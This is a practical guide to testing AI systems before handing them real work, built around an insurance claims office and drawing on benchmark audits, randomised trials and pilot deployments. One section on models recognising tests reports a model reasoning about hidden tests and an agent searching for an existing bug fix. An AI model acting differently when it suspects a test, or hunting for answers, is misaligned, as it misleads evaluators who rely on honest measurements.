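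The claims office can do much the same by giving the model a copy of each file as it stood on the day of the decision. The model should keep the tools it would have in live work. If the job involves checking policy numbers against a register, the test should include a copy of the register from that day, without later payments.

### Settling the right answers beforehand

The quickest way to get an answer key is to use the decisions staff made at the time, but staff make mistakes. Suppose they got 4% of claims wrong and the model gets 1% wrong, independently of them. If every claim has only two possible answers, the model disagrees with the key in 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 4.9%, of cases. The model would barely meet the 5% limit, because staff mistakes account for about 4 of those 4.9 percentage points. A model that made exactly the same mistakes as staff would match the key on every claim,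 despite getting 4% of them wrong.

Public benchmarks have had the same trouble despite far more checking. Three engineers reviewed each task before it entered SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details such as a particular function name and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

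That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. When scores are this close to that limit, a few extra points could come from remembering the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated process with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, while panels of five engineers identified 249. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

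Faulty marking can also raise scores. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best model scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, copied fixes or lucky guesses about what the tests required.

Bad answer keys may explain part of the overconfidence in models' self-reports, because a model that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Princeton's tracker, used 50 airline customer-service tasks, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. On the 26 sound tasks alone, every model was more accurate, and the models' stated confidence generally matched their results better. Faulty tasks may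 also have inflated the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, but about 16% of those tasks are faulty, which could account for only part of the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy.

In the claims office, two experienced staff members should decide each test claim separately, without seeing the original outcome or the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The answer key should accept any payment within a reasonable range and require only what the policy requires. It should also cover the whole result, because a model that pays the right customer ten times too much will pass if the office checks only whether it chose to pay or refuse. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

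Before using the key to grade the model, the office can try it on some decisions by its best staff. If the key rejects work that everyone considers good, the key needs correcting.

### Testing the model together with its software

A language model works through a harness, the software that passes it information, gives it tools and manages its memory. Changing the harness can change the result more than changing the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

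In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The table shows scores and total running costs, rounded to the nearest $100, at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
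|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The better-performing harness was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize keeps both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between suppliers, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its supplier built for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

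The claims office can't answer its question from either score, because it will use a third arrangement. It should test the model with the same instructions, tools, memory settings and time limits it plans to use for real claims. Otherwise, a small fault in the setup can look like a lack of ability. Princeton's agent failed every task that involved an Excel file because one software component was missing.

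The system to be tested may include more than one model. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, points out that large-scale users run an outer system that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to one or more agents and checks the results, whereas benchmarks mostly test one agent on one task. If the office plans to have one agent read the files and another write to customers, it should test them together.

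### Running each case more than once

A model that handles a claim correctly once can get the same claim wrong another day. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. They set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's answers, to zero where the supplier allowed it. Results still varied, because small rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers can change an answer.

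Princeton's tracker scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Over five runs, all successes or all failures give 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. Agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The most accurate agent, at 80%, averages 0.85. Since a task with mixed results scores only 0.36 or 0.04, this agent must have had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of its tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

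A single average does not show this variation. Two models could each settle 90% of claims correctly but fail in different ways. The first always fails on the same tenth of claims. If those claims share a recognisable feature, such as a foreign-language receipt, staff can take them over. The second has a 10% chance of failing each time it handles a claim, whatever the claim, so staff have no particular group to set aside. It has a 59% chance of getting a given claim right five times in a row, and it may give different answers to two customers with identical losses.

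A system's accuracy can also depend on how its instructions are worded. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the models kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, according to the tracker's figures. The models handled simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, much better. Customers will describe a lost suitcase in their own words, so the test should use their original letters rather than a clerk's summaries.

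Repeated runs don't add claims to the sample, so the office should average the runs for each claim and calculate its interval from the number of claims. If the average error rate over 300 claims is 3%, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. That includes the 5% limit, so the model hasn't yet passed, even though its average is below the limit.

### What the test costs

For short office tasks, most of the cost of testing is expert time. Suppose a test uses 300 claims, each claim takes 20 minutes to prepare, and two experts each spend 15 minutes per claim on the answer. That comes to 250 hours, or $15,000 at $60 an hour, not counting the time to settle their disagreements. Running the system five times on each claim, at 50 cents a run, adds $750.

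Longer tasks take far more work to check and far more computation to run. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers to check 138 existing tasks. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that some evaluations now process between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments) per task.

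Someone also has to check that the test itself works. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewers who read about 75 records of runs and find no fault can rule out a fault rate above 5%, assuming that they notice 80% of the faults. This is the rule of three again, adjusted for missed faults: 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75. These faults include broken tools, unclear answer formats, exposed answers and questions that a model can answer by guessing.

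If the office rewrites the model's instructions after studying its mistakes on a test, a second test on the same claims partly measures how well the new instructions fit them. The office therefore needs one set of claims for improving the instructions and another that it leaves untouched until the final test. When a new version of the model arrives, the office can reuse the files only if neither it nor the supplier has used them to train that version.

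### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that a task is a test and may then act differently than in real use. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one of the software repair tasks referred to hidden tests that would check its work. Jain describes an agent that worked out from its surroundings that someone had already fixed the bug, and then searched for the fix.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and conversation records drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it changes its behaviour as a result. The models are also more than a year old now, and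 more capable ones may do better.

Real claims in their usual format give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented claims do. The model could still work less carefully after processing thousands of live claims than it did in the test, and only results from live work can show whether this happens.

### From separate tasks to a whole job

A well-made test can still overstate a model's fitness for a job if it gives the model everything at the start. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks of paid work: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The tasks take people an average of 29, 7 and 2 hours respectively, but in all three benchmarks the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. It can't ask what the client meant or adjust to comments on a draft.

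One GDPval task is close to the claims office's work. The model has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports and some images, all supplied at the start. In a real office, someone first has to notice that the claim needs investigating, commission the investigators and follow up on late reports. APEX-Agents is somewhat messier because it adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects. None of the three includes a company's wider policies and habits, and removing private details from the material may also have made the tasks simpler.

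Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to be useful in practice, mainly as assistants that carry out separate tasks while people spend more time planning, delegating and checking. They base this on the design of the benchmarks and did not measure how the same models perform in whole jobs. Their comparison with programming supports the argument, since coding agents now write much of the code while people still decide what to build. The benchmarks may understate what models can do, because some harnesses lacked suitable software or gave the models awkward tools.

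A model's success rate on whole claims can be much lower than its success rate on each step, even when each step looks reliable. The office described the work as four steps: reading the file, deciding, paying and writing to the customer. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. That figure would be higher if errors tended to fall on the same claims, and lower for claims that need several letters.

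The office can bring its test closer to the job by scoring how the model handles each claim from start to finish and by including files with something missing. If every claim could be settled from its file, the test would not reveal whether the model guesses when it should ask. For a suitcase claim without a receipt, the model may first need to ask the customer for one, and a staff member can play the customer. Some cases should require the model to hand the claim to a person.

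## Running a trial against human workers

A test on closed claims shows how often the AI system gets a claim wrong, but not whether the office's staff would have done better. The office may not even know its own error rate. A head-to-head trial measures both the staff and the system, and it comes in two designs. In a blind comparison, people and the system complete the same tasks, and judges compare the finished work without knowing who produced it. In a randomised trial, the office randomly assigns each new case to a person or to the system, then compares the outcomes of the two groups.

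A blind comparison puts no customer at risk and can finish in weeks, but it measures only what a judge can see in the finished work. A randomised trial can also measure what happens later, such as whether customers appeal, but it exposes real people to the system's mistakes.

### Comparing finished work

For a blind comparison, the claims office could give 300 recent claims to both its staff and the model, with the same files and rules. A clerk then removes the names, puts the decisions and letters into one format to help keep judges from recognising the model's style, and shuffles the order within each pair. Experienced adjusters from another branch judge the pairs. If staff spend 20 minutes on each claim and three judges spend 15 minutes each on every pair, the comparison takes 325 hours and costs $19,500 at $60 an hour.

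The office could save some of that by using decisions from its archive. Another advantage is that the people who made those decisions didn't know anyone would compare their work with a machine's, so they had no reason to take extra care.

The result can depend on what the judges are asked. Suppose the model and the staff each write to the same 100 customers. Judges prefer the model's letter in 60 of the 100 pairs because it is clearer and kinder, but 15 of the model's letters state the wrong amount, compared with 4 of the staff's. The model wins if the office asks which letter is better overall and the judges don't check the amounts, but it loses clearly if the office asks which letters could be sent.

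### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems with freelancers on whole projects in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, recruiting 358 who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there and gathering 550 samples of finished work. They dropped some projects, including those that required contact with a client or produced files that judges couldn't easily open, which left 240. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, sound effects and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

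Buying work that freelancers had already done kept down the cost of the human side of the trial. The freelancers received an average of $41 per sample, while the original prices of the projects in the final set totaled nearly $144,000.

Each AI system receives the client's brief and the input files. Human judges then compare its result with the freelancer's. The system passes a project if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the system passes. The judges know which version is the freelancer's, so a judge who expects poor work from a machine could mark the AI's version down.

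Three judges vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the judges are reliable than it seems, because early systems failed almost every project. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so high agreement on the newest systems would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

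When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record, with two different published scores. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects the judges had evaluated when the American government restricted access to the model. That works out to 35 successes. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI, gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. The most likely explanation is that the Center evaluated the remaining projects after access returned and the model passed three of them.

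Both figures are now out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 of the 240 projects. This is the supplier's own table, but Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the same number from the index's leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, one project fewer. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 would run from about 35% to 48%.

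Better models account for only part of the rise in success rates since 2025, because later tests also gave the systems more resources. The first systems could spend up to $30 on a project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each system also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A firm that uses the same model through a plain chat window should expect a lower success rate.

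The index also overstates how much a customer would save, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and counts only the freelancer's price for those projects. Suppose a system costs $50 per project and passes 40% of them, and a freelancer charges $200 for each of the others. By the index's method, the average cost is 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $200 = $140, which is $60 less than hiring the freelancer for every project. But the customer also pays for the failed attempts, so the true average is $50 + 0.6 × $200 = $170, and the saving falls to $30. Paying a skilled designer for half an hour to check whether each result is usable could use up that $30.

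That inspection takes work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was crude. A judge had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, but it overrated the newer systems by a factor of two to three, so people still do the scoring.

The average rate doesn't show how widely results differ between types of work. The early successes were mostly in audio, simple images, report writing and finding data. Of the early failures, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as the time a person needed went up, so a principal can't assume that short jobs are safer to hand over than long ones. Current models finish in minutes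 some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Why GDPval gives a different picture

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI systems with professionals, gave a far more favourable result than the Remote Labor Index, which appeared a month later. The best system on the Remote Labor Index passed 2.5% of its projects. GDPval used tasks for 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In blind comparisons on 220 of these tasks, judges rated the work of the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of cases, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

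The best model scored about 74% in OpenAI's later results, and in March 2026 the company reported 83% for GPT-5.4. It has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. That figure compares two models, so a principal can't use it to judge how either compares with people.

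| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Writing, research and administration | Design, 3D, video, audio and data projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Do judges know which work is human? | No | Yes |
| What counts as success | As good as or better than the expert's work | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Best result in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
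| A later result | 83% (March 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Language models are strongest at producing documents, and Mazeika and colleagues chose their projects partly because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on software, research and writing. They read GDPval as evidence that AI can assist in many professions, which is weaker than showing that it can do a whole project.

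The pass marks also differ. When a tie counts as a success, two equally good workers both score above 50%. If judges call a fraction *t* of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, each worker's score is (1 − *t*)/2 + *t*, or 50% plus half of *t*. With ties in 20% of the pairs, a system exactly as good as the experts scores 60%. Work can also win a comparison and still be unusable, since the expert's version may have needed another draft too. The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether a client would accept the result, which is closer to what a principal needs to know.

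An employer can also hold AI systems to the stricter standard it applies to its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, testing AI systems on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and work that falls this far short may have to be redone. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, reached the standard for an employee.

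OpenAI calculated that models completed GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that the calculation counts only the model's running time and the supplier's fees, not the time people spend checking the output, asking for changes and fitting it into their other work.

### Choosing the human side

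The people in a comparison can be much better or worse than the people whose work the principal wants to hand over. The Remote Labor Index includes only freelance projects that somebody finished and was willing to show to researchers. It leaves out freelancers who miss deadlines or deliver nothing, so it sets a higher standard than the average outcome of hiring a freelancer. The claims office would set too low a standard if it compared the model with temporary staff in their first month.

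The human workers should have their usual tools and time. If staff already use an AI assistant to summarise files, a trial that takes it away compares the model with a way of working the office no longer uses. Time limits can also favour either side. A limit of ten minutes per claim would hardly affect the model, but it could double the errors of a person who normally takes twenty.

Judges should have no stake in the result, which rules out adjusters whose jobs depend on it and the manager who bought the system. Blinding protects against bias only if the judges can't tell the versions apart. The office can check by having them guess, after each verdict, which version came from the model. If they guess right much more often than half the time, their preferences may have affected the scores.

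### Assigning live cases at random

A randomised trial starts with a rule for which claims are eligible. A computer then randomly assigns each new eligible claim to staff or to the model, after the office has registered it and before anyone has read it. If a supervisor chose instead, the comparison would partly measure her choices. It is better to randomise by customer than by claim, so that someone with two claims from the same trip doesn't get two different treatments.

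The office should count every case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the model later passes it to a person. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose one claim in ten is hard, and staff get 2% of ordinary claims and 22% of hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 4%. Now suppose the model escalates every hard claim and gets 3% of the ordinary ones wrong. If the office leaves out the escalated claims, the model appears to do better than the staff, with an error rate of 3% against their 4%, even though it makes more errors than they do on ordinary claims.

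The main drawbacks of a trial are that it takes months and that measuring outcomes can be expensive. A non-inferiority test with a one-point margin needs about 6,000 claims on each side if staff and model both have a 4% error rate. At 20,000 eligible claims a year, that takes seven months. Expert review of all 12,000 decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take 3,000 hours and cost $180,000. Counting appeals and complaints would cost almost nothing but would miss most overpayments, because customers seldom complain about them. A company that is going to introduce a system anyway can build random assignment into the rollout, as Alibaba did.

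In one of the largest trials of this kind, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Professional recruiters predicted that the AI interviews would give worse results.

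The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. These are relative increases; the share of applicants who received an offer rose from 8.7% to 9.7%. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

Retention is the most informative of the three outcomes, because more offers could mean only that the AI made applicants sound better than they were. If so, more of the new employees should have left or lost their jobs within weeks, and that didn't happen. Jabarian and Henkel also analysed the transcripts and found that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may explain the result.

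The voice agent had technical problems in about 7% of its interviews, and about 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. The increases include these applicants, so the gains from the other interviews outweighed the losses. A firm that hires for scarce skills might be less willing to lose one applicant in twenty.

Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, based on their review of the interviews and the results of a standardised test. They gave the test more weight when an AI had conducted the interview. The trial therefore supports delegating interviews to an AI in a firm where people evaluate the answers. It provides no evidence on what would happen if the AI also chose whom to hire, or if the firm no longer had recruiters who could recognise a good interview.

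### Waiting for the outcome that matters

Thirty days of follow-up would be too short for breast-cancer screening, where a missed tumour may take two years to come to light. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their X-ray images read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, an AI system gave each image a risk score, and one radiologist read the images with low scores while two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

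In the early results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The share of screened women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% in the standard group.

But a higher detection rate doesn't prove that the screening is better. Some small tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of those leads to unnecessary treatment. Doctors therefore also count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Many of these are tumours that the screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be more dangerous.

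The trial's interval-cancer results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That is 12% fewer, but with only 175 cases among 100,000 women, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of a 20% increase, so the AI procedure narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

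In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial doesn't show that the AI could screen alone. It does support replacing the second reader with the AI for most women. A hospital that also wants to drop the remaining reader would need a new trial.

The claims office has delayed outcomes too. A customer who accepts too little for water damage may find mould a year later, and a fraudster whose first claim succeeded may file a second. The office should keep following the claims in both groups after the trial ends, and it can set the date of the final count before the trial begins.

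### When people won't work without AI

A trial needs people who do the work without AI, and in some occupations they are becoming hard to find. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found this in its trials with software developers. Those trials compared people who could use AI with people who couldn't, so they measured how much AI helps people rather than how well it does the work alone.

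In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

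METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, that its method was becoming unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in its previous trial, which probably made refusal more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

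The tasks that people hold back from a trial are likely to be the ones AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero, however carefully the researchers randomise the rest.

Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought AI now probably speeds developers up by more than these figures suggest, but called the data only weak evidence of how much. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and did other things while they waited, so it was no longer clear how to count the hours spent on a task.

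An office can also lose its comparison group by dismissing the workers in it. If the claims office hands over all its luggage claims and the model's error rate later rises, nobody will know whether the model has got worse or the claims have got harder. The office could instead continue to assign a random 5% of claims to people, which is 1,000 claims a year if it receives 20,000. Detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 8% takes about 550 claims each from people and the model, so the office could detect a doubling within about seven months, but it would miss a rise of one percentage point. Assigning these claims to people would also keep a few of them in practice in case the office ever has to take the work back.

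### Old results and unmeasured duties

By the time a careful trial ends, the supplier may have replaced the model. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and passed 17.9% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Ten weeks later, its successor was listed at 41.3%. The claims office's seven-month trial could easily outlast two versions. A system's failure in an old trial is therefore poor evidence that a current system would fail.

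The office can reduce this problem by making the trial easy to repeat. It can keep the random assignment running, fix the model version for a set period, and start a new count whenever the version changes. The human error rate changes more slowly, so a good estimate of it may serve for several model versions, as long as the mix of claims stays the same.

A trial measures only the duties included in its tasks. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose value can only be judged later, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions made a fair comparison possible, but because of them, a score of 41% doesn't mean that an AI system can do 41% of freelancers' jobs.

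Claims staff do more than settle claims. They notice that six customers have sent the same photograph of a broken suitcase, tell the product team that customers don't understand a clause in the policy, and train new colleagues. If each handler spends a quarter of the week on such work, replacing four of them leaves one full-time job's worth of work undone, even if the model settles every claim correctly. The office can have its handlers record these duties for two weeks before the trial, then decide who would take them over.

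## Running a pilot deployment

A pilot deployment lets the office see how customers respond to the model, how often the model passes a claim to a person, and what happens to the work that stays with staff. A pilot can include the random assignment of live cases described above, which makes its results much easier to interpret.

### From shadow mode to a wider share

The safest way to start is shadow mode, in which the model processes each new claim as it arrives but staff still make every decision that takes effect. Staff should decide without seeing the model's answer, because it may sway them, and the office would then mistake their decisions for independent agreement with the model.

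Shadow mode avoids two problems with testing on closed claims. The outcome doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak into the file, and nobody has tidied the files or chosen which ones to include. The main cost is expert time. At 20,000 eligible claims a year, about 3,100 arrive in eight weeks. If the model and the staff disagree on 6% of them, experts have about 185 claims to settle. They should also check some of the agreements, say 200 at random, because the model and the staff can make the same mistake. At 15 minutes each, these 385 reviews take 96 hours and cost about $5,800.

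Customers never see the model's messages in shadow mode, which protects them but limits what the office can learn. If the model drafts a request for a missing receipt, nobody sends it, so the office can't tell whether the customer would have understood it.

The office can then give the model a small random share of the claims, such as 10%, or about 40 a week. At first, a staff member approves each decision before it takes effect. This stage measures the model and its checker together, so the office also needs a period in which staff check most decisions only after they take effect. Refusals and large payments always need approval first.

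If the results are good, the office can move to a larger share of claims, such as half. Some problems appear only at higher volumes. When the model handles 40 claims a week, one experienced handler can deal promptly with every claim it passes on, but at 190 a week those claims may start to queue. Real savings also appear only at this stage, because an office can't reorganise a team around 40 claims a week.

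### What to settle before the launch

The office first has to choose whether to randomise claims, workers or branches. Randomising claims gives the most information for a given number of claims. Randomising workers or branches is better if workers who have the model for some claims might handle their other claims differently too. In either case, the office should assign the model by chance rather than ask for volunteers, because branches that volunteer are likely to be the enthusiastic ones, and perhaps the best organised.

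Randomising branches rather than individual claims reduces the effective sample size, because claims from the same branch tend to resemble each other. With ten branches, 1,000 claims from each and a correlation of only 0.01 between claims in the same branch, the formula for grouped cases divides the sample size by about 11. The 10,000 claims are then equivalent to about 910 independent ones.

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the model. Suppose the error rate in the pilot branches falls from 5% to 4.5%, which looks like a success. If it falls from 5% to 4% in the other branches over the same months, perhaps because a new form has made claims clearer, the pilot branches have done half a point worse than expected. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

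effect = (pilot after − pilot before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The follow-up has to be long enough for slow outcomes to appear, and it should be equally long for every claim. If the model settles claims faster than staff do, customers whose claims it settled will have had more time to complain by any given date, and the model will look worse than it is. The office can avoid this by counting only complaints made within a fixed period after each decision, such as 90 days.

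The office should break down results by type of claim, but only for a few types chosen in advance. If it looks at 20 types and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that the AI system will look harmful for at least one of them by luck.

Luck also affects the stopping rule. Suppose staff check all 40 of the model's claims each week, and the office stops the pilot after any week with five or more errors. A model with the same 4% error rate as the staff has a 2% chance of triggering the rule in any one week, but a 24% chance over 13 weeks. A model with an 8% error rate has a 96% chance over the same 13 weeks. The rule is a useful reason to pause and investigate, but chance triggers it too often for it to serve as a final verdict. Good early results are not a reason to approve the model ahead of schedule, because one lucky month would then be enough for approval.

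### What a pilot costs

During a pilot the office pays for two ways of working at once. In shadow mode it saves nothing, because staff still handle every claim. Later, supervision can use up most of the savings. If a claim takes staff 20 minutes, a model that needs no help saves 20 minutes per claim. If the model refers 65% of its claims to staff, who spend 20 minutes on each of those and five minutes checking each of the rest, staff time averages 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 5, or 14.75 minutes per claim. The saving falls to about five minutes, or about $5 at $60 an hour.

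Customers bear another part of the cost. A three-month pilot on 10% of the claims covers 500 of them. If the model's error rate is 8% and the staff's is 4%, the pilot causes 20 extra errors, which cost $40,000 at $2,000 each. Handing over all the claims for the same three months would cause 200 extra errors and cost $400,000.

### Alibaba's experiment with an AI agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a pilot that met several of these conditions. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent in customer service on its shopping platform Taobao. The agent could identify a customer's problem, ask questions and carry out a standard solution. It handled only routine requests that Alibaba had classified as eligible, and each of its chats had a human supervisor who could take over.

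Alibaba randomly assigned 647 service workers to two groups. From 15 to 31 August, 302 supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves, while 345 continued to handle all their chats themselves. The first two weeks of August served as a baseline for the difference-in-differences calculation. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible or not in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same type of chat across groups.

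| | All chats | Eligible for the AI | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 100% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Chat duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.06, not significant | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within 7 days | +0.3 points, not significant | +2.3 points, not significant | +0.2 points, not significant |

A manager who looked only at the first column would have seen faster service and no significant change in ratings. But customers were clearly less satisfied with the chats that the AI was there to handle. The average hid this because those chats were such a small share of the total:

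0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = −0.024 + 0.086 = +0.062

This rough sum is close to the measured change of 0.055 points. Even if ratings on the other chats had stayed the same, the overall average would have dropped by only 0.024 points. The standard error of the overall estimate was 0.033, so a pilot of this size could not have detected that drop without separating the two types of chat.

By the same arithmetic, if both effects stayed the same while the AI's share grew, the average rating would start to fall once the AI handled more than about 18% of the chats. In reality the effects would probably change too.

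Perhaps the most surprising result is that workers with the AI improved on chats it never touched. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched away from such chats less often and spent less time on other conversations, probably because the AI had taken over part of their load. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on these chats, whereas pay for eligible chats, according to the paper, depended only on their number. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the same workers would have handled both groups of chats, and the comparison would have missed this improvement.

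The experiment can also look larger than it is. The data cover 680,676 chats, but only about 11,500 of them were eligible chats in the group that had the AI. Customers rated 17% of all chats. Response rates were similar in the two groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but the ratings don't show what customers thought of the other 83%.

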